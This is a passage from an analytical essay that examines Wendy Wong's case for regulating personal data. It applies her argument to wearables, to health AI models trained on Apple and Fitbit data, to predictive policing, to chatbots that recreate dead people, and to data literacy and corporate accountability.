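This is a good argument against the view that personal data means only the kind of details printed in a passport, but a weaker one against the GDPR, which already covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including mouse movements. The GDPR's special category deals with how much harm the data could do, and a trace can identify someone without revealing much else about them.

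There are good reasons for treating some bodily data more strictly. Nobody can replace a stolen genome the way a bank can replace a stolen card within days. Criminals' prices seem to reflect this. Doherty and colleagues cite a 2021 report that a health record could sell for up to $250 on the dark web, compared with $5.40 for a payment card. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) argues for legal protection specific to faces and cites Denmark's move to give people copyright in their own faces, though Wong's case against ownership would count against that remedy.

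Wong is right, however, that data outside a sensitive category can still reveal sensitive facts. Location data that place a phone at a cancer clinic every Tuesday morning can reveal an illness without measuring the body. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar point in 2022, when it held that data can fall into the special category even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. But it is hard to limit this principle, because a collector with enough other data could infer something about health from almost any trace. If the special category included nearly everything, it would no longer single out sensitive data for extra protection.

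Wong singles out DNA as especially personal, and in her 2021 article she calls the face "a fundamental part of who we are as a species". A law could judge data by what collectors can do with them, as Wong does, and still give extra protection to the few kinds that people can never change.

### What the recordings are good for

People also benefit from these devices. Wang cites a 2015 randomised trial in which a programme built around a Fitbit increased the daily steps of sedentary adults. Wearables can give early warning of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Doherty and colleagues report that researchers have used data from wearables to predict COVID-19 diagnoses and monitor influenza outbreaks. Large health studies in the United States and Britain now use wearables too. Wong thinks it would be wrong to prevent all data sharing, and told the Schwartz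 Reisman Institute that data and AI have "great potential to improve lives".

Some of these benefits require more data collection than others. A watch can check for an irregular heartbeat without sending pulse data anywhere, and Wang recommends processing data on the device where possible. Tracking an epidemic, however, requires pooling readings from many people. Researchers also can't always tell in advance which data will matter, which makes data minimisation awkward for them.

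Wong told The Creative Process that she might make an exception to minimisation for climate science, where more data make for better models. But her example was soil samples from a lake in Ontario, which have no autonomy or dignity to violate, so it is little help in judging a study of a million people's pulses.

Before interviewing activists, Wong must pass a university ethics review that covers how she will obtain consent, what would happen to people if the data got out, and how they can withdraw, even halfway through an interview. Health researchers at universities work under similar rules. A company that sells trackers usually faces no such review before it records millions of customers. It asks for their consent in a privacy policy. Doherty and colleagues found that these policies take about 26 minutes to read on average, and up to 97% of users accept such terms without fully understanding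 them.

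## What the argument implies for AI trained on data about people

Customers who click "agree" may also be supplying data for AI. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that AI needs computing power, new algorithms and data, and that public debate too often leaves out the data. "If we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms," she said. On this view, a regulator can limit what companies collect about people and what they do with it, without having to work out what goes on inside a model.

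### Where the police have already looked

In UBC Okanagan News, Wong gives the example of software trained on records of past policing to predict where police should patrol. If officers have spent more time in poorer neighbourhoods, they will have recorded more crime there, and the software will send them back.

A hypothetical example shows how this sustains itself. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and each patrol car detects five offences a month. Police send eight cars to one neighbourhood and two to the other, so they record 40 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Even if nobody wrote prejudice into its code, software that divides ten cars in proportion to recorded crime will send eight and two again, and the next month's records will seem to confirm that split.

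Wong is right that the problem starts in the data, but it can be corrected without changing the crime records. Dividing each neighbourhood's recorded offences by its number of patrol cars gives five offences per car in both. This correction requires more data, in this case the patrol logs. Collecting less data would not have helped the poorer neighbourhood, so regulating data has to mean more than reducing how much is collected.

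### Language models and human subjects

Wong has applied her concern to language models in a reply to the AI researcher Samuel Bowman. Her website lists it as *Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data*, published in the journal *Critical AI* and dated June 2025. Its subtitle places these models "in the Context of Human Rights", which fits her view that AI makers neglect the people their data came from.

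In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Bowman argues that a model need not express the values found in the web text it learned from, because developers can train it further. If so, rules about web text would control only part of how a model behaves, which matters for Wong's wider claim. Wong could answer that much of this further training relies on people's ratings of the model's answers, which are also data from people.

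Wong told The Creative Process that AI differs from other computer applications because it depends on data taken from people. She compared its makers with social scientists like herself, who must obtain consent, provide safeguards and let people withdraw. A blogger whose posts help to train a language model usually gets none of these protections. The comparison isn't exact, since an interviewer draws out things that nobody had written down, while the blogger chose to publish. But publishing a post for readers doesn't obviously mean agreeing to every later use of it.

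### The Dadbot

Consent is easier to arrange when the data come from one person. In 2016, James Vlahos learned that his father was dying and, with his father's permission, began building a chatbot that would talk like him. According to the passages of Wong's book that Poon quotes, Vlahos collected 91,970 of his father's words, about ten hours of speech at 150 words a minute. He designed conversations about subjects such as his father's childhood, marriage and career. The bot had to reproduce his father's insults and sarcasm but drop the jokes if the user was sad. Vlahos later founded HereAfter AI to offer something similar to other families.

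The Dadbot meets Wong's standard unusually well. The father knew what his son was making and could choose what to tell him. Wong is more worried about technology that can revive people from data they generated for other reasons, in ways they might not have agreed to. She connects this worry with discretion, meaning people's freedom to present themselves differently to different listeners. People talk differently to the police than to their friends. A woman who has died could not object if a bot built from everything she wrote spoke to her grandchildren in the tone she used only with her divorce lawyer.

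Using AI to recreate people after they die could reduce their autonomy while they are alive, even if the dead can't be harmed. Living people care what happens to them after death, which is partly why they write wills, and a person who expects a company to recreate her might write more guardedly now.

Limits on data collection do less to prevent the other revival that Poon mentions. In 2020, a hologram of Robert Kardashian told his daughter Kim that she had married the most genius man in the world, Kanye West. Kardashian had died more than ten years before the wedding, so no record of his life could have contained that opinion. If anything was wrong, it was attributing to him an opinion he never expressed, and a few old recordings are enough to do that. A law against it would have to govern what people may make a likeness say, even if they obtained every recording properly.

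### Learning from 161,855 people's watches

Models trained on wearable data draw on far more people. Wong has not discussed the two examples below, so any claim here about what her view would require of them extends her argument.

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Apple trained on about 2.5 billion hours of records from 161,855 people. The model takes in a week of hourly figures for 27 measures, such as step count, resting heart rate and walking speed, rather than the raw signal from the sensors, and turns each week into a list of numbers. Apple trained it to produce similar lists for weeks from the same person and different lists for weeks from different people. Researchers can then fit a simple formula that uses these lists to estimate whether someone has a particular condition.

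Erturk and colleagues tested the model on 57 health-related tasks. It beat a simpler method based on averages on 39 of the 47 tasks about medical history and medication. It did better still when they combined it with an earlier model of the pulse signal. Given one week from a pregnancy and one from outside it, the combination would rank the pregnant week higher about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For respiratory infections the figure was 76%. It also estimated people's ages to within two and a half years on average, though some of the 27 measures already take age into account.

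The data came from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which meets many of the conditions in Wong's comparison with university research. Truslow, Spillane and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding activity and physiology at scale* that an outside ethics board approved the study and that participants choose which types of data to share. Apple sees coded data, and only certain staff at a Boston hospital can see names and contact details. According to the American Heart Association's *Apple Heart & Movement Study FAQs*, participants must also renew their consent every two years. Erturk and colleagues withheld the finished model because of what participants had consented to.

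Withdrawal is a weaker protection, because a participant can leave at any time but the study keeps the data it already has. Apple's *Sensor & Usage Data & Privacy* (2025) states that people cannot "delete or unshare" sensor data they have given to a study. *Real-world longitudinal data collected from the SleepHealth mobile app study* describes the same practice, so it isn't unique to Apple.

Google's SensorLM, a model that links sensor readings with written descriptions, relied on a broader kind of permission. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) trained it on 59.7 million hours of data from 103,643 users of Fitbits and Pixel Watches in 127 countries, recorded over two months in 2024. Without any examples labelled for the task, it could often tell 20 activities apart, while two general-purpose language models did little better than chance. Its results on anxiety were much more modest.

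Under the consent wording that Zhang and colleagues quote, people agreed that Fitbit would use their data to develop "new health and wellness products and services for you and others". The data would include steps, heart rate and sleep, but not names or email addresses. A customer could accept this without imagining software that describes her day in sentences. The training also counted as exempt from the main US rules on human subjects research, because the researchers used data without identifying details and agreed not to contact or re-identify anyone.

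That exemption is awkward for Wong because university rules are strict about interviews but much looser about reusing existing records. Making AI companies follow them would leave a model like SensorLM largely as it is. Her view seems to require companies to do more, by giving wearers a specific explanation before training begins, applying withdrawals to later versions of the model, and giving wearers some say in what the model is for. She would also have reason to question whether removing names is enough. Apple's model learned what makes one person's weeks resemble each other, and in principle such a model could help someone match an unnamed week of data to a named one.

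### What a withdrawal can change

Deleting a participant's records from a server doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. Wong can answer that this is a reason to set limits before collection. Regulators can also make companies delete the models themselves. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. But destroying a whole model is a disproportionate response to one person's withdrawal. A more practical rule would require companies to exclude the data of people who have withdrawn whenever they train a new version.

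Even then, the new version would hardly differ. Each participant contributed about 94 of the 15.14 million weeks of data used to train Apple's model. Among the first 82,809 people in the study, 3.24% withdrew within a year, according to Truslow and colleagues. If the same share of the people whose data trained the model withdrew, more than 156,000 would remain. The right to withdraw protects a person's choice to take part or not, but influence over the model again depends on people acting together.

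A finding by Zhang and colleagues strengthens Wong's case for data minimisation. For some versions of SensorLM, the benefit of extra data began to shrink after 12 million hours, about a fifth of what the researchers had. A regulator could reasonably ask a company why it needs the rest.

But that result concerned recognising common activities, and pregnancy is rarer. Only 145 people in Truslow and colleagues' group reported being pregnant in their first medical survey, and a fifth of the group would have included about 29 of them. A limit that does little harm to a model learning to recognise cycling could make a model for detecting a rare disease useless.

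The Apple study, which opened in November 2019, has supplied data for other work that strict minimisation might rule out. *Deep sleep homeostatic response to naturalistic sleep loss* used sleep-stage data that 44,564 of the study's participants recorded between November 2022 and May 2023. *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* (2024) mentions another model, RelCon, that learned to recognise activities from the movement data of about 87,000 participants.

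A sensible version of minimisation could allow such work if participants had agreed to a broad area of research, could refuse particular kinds of data and had to renew their consent. The Apple study already meets these conditions. But the people who agree may not be typical. Truslow and colleagues' group was 74% male and 72% white, and a model that learns mostly from men may serve women less well. Fixing that means persuading more women to share their data, so this is another case where equality requires collecting more.

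### Where rules about data run out

Some AI learns without data about people. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Developers now train language models partly on text that other models have written, and partly by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Rules about human data give regulators little control over these parts of training.

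Calling a health model's training data synthetic can be misleading, because the data may still come from real people. Software wrote SensorLM's descriptions from templates, but one of them reports a mood, "Frustrated", that a person had logged at 6:30 p.m. Even computer-generated pulse records reflect the real people whose records were used to train the generator. Wong's argument therefore still applies to most AI that makes predictions about bodies. It applies much less to what a model learns from chess or programming, where her claim about regulating algorithms through data is too strong.

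Harm also depends on who uses a model. A model that detects early signs of pregnancy could help a midwife offer care or help an employer pass a woman over for promotion, even though its training data are the same in both cases. Wong calls for constraints on "how data are collected and used", and these could protect the woman, because the employer would need her step counts and heart rate to run the model and a ban could keep him from getting them. But a fraudster who asks a language model for a convincing letter may need no personal data at all, so preventing that takes rules about the model and its users. If Wong counted those rules as regulating data too, her claim would be true but would no longer help a government decide where to start.

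### Literacy and accountable companies

Wong calls data literacy probably the most important large-scale, long-term solution. She wants people to understand why their devices do what they do, rather than just learn to use a phone. She also wants them to understand how many human decisions about data and assumptions lie behind an answer from ChatGPT. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Wong proposes making data literacy part of the right to education. She praises Estonia's school programmes. Because changing a curriculum takes years, she wants governments to fund libraries to teach adults in the meantime. She also wants engineers to learn more about the social effects of what they build.

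Libraries are a practical place to teach data literacy, since they already teach people to find and judge information and are open to those who left school long ago. But a customer who understood every word of Fitbit's consent wording could still only have accepted or refused it. Wong sees the problem with leaving everything to individuals, and told UBC Okanagan that handing someone a long document full of jargon is "like passing the buck". The greater benefit of literacy is that it might lead voters to ask harder questions and participants to organise.

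Her other remedy, holding technology companies accountable, is the subject of her January 2026 Globe and Mail column, *It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives*. In her 2023 summary, she had argued that governing means creating order by setting and enforcing rules, and that large technology companies do this for more people than any state does. Meta, for example, decides what more than three billion people may post. Yet international human rights law places its main duties on states and expects businesses only to respect human rights, and Wong asks what happens if they don't.

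The description of a company as a governor fits Apple's study fairly well. Apple sponsors the study, runs the app, stores the data and may use them to develop products, without sharing any profits with participants. The ethics board and the hospital provide some of the checks that citizens expect on a government. But participants don't elect the board, and its job of protecting them as research subjects is narrower than deciding what Apple should build. Calling a company a governor doesn't settle who should hold it to account, and states can already pass laws that bind it. Wong complains that legislators drafting AI rules have listened mainly to the businesses that profit from AI. Legislators could correct that without a new theory of government.

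### What 550 people asked for

Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* gives some idea of what people might say if asked. The lab ran deliberative polls, in which a representative sample discusses an issue before giving its views, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. In both countries, participants most strongly supported letting users control when a device processes its surroundings and when it captures data.

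The two groups differed over who else should decide. American participants favoured individual choice in public places and wanted workplaces and schools to have the main say on their own premises. Indian participants leaned slightly towards government rules for public places and also saw a significant role for government in workplaces and schools. Wong grounds stakeholding in universal rights, but people who hold the same rights may still want different institutions to protect them.

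Participants also broadly supported AI agents that respond to emotional cues. An agent can't do that without recording something about a person's voice, face, words or pulse, so these participants were in effect asking for more bodily data. Wong would have to accept their choice or argue that human rights limit what even a well-informed public may choose. She could argue the latter, since human rights often restrain majorities, but then it would be harder to present data minimisation as simply what stakeholders want.

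Meta, which sells camera glasses with an AI assistant, collaborated on the forums, but nothing in the published findings requires it to act on them. Only the user has the control that participants liked best. Smart glasses also collect data about other people, such as someone sitting opposite the wearer on a train, who can't turn them off.
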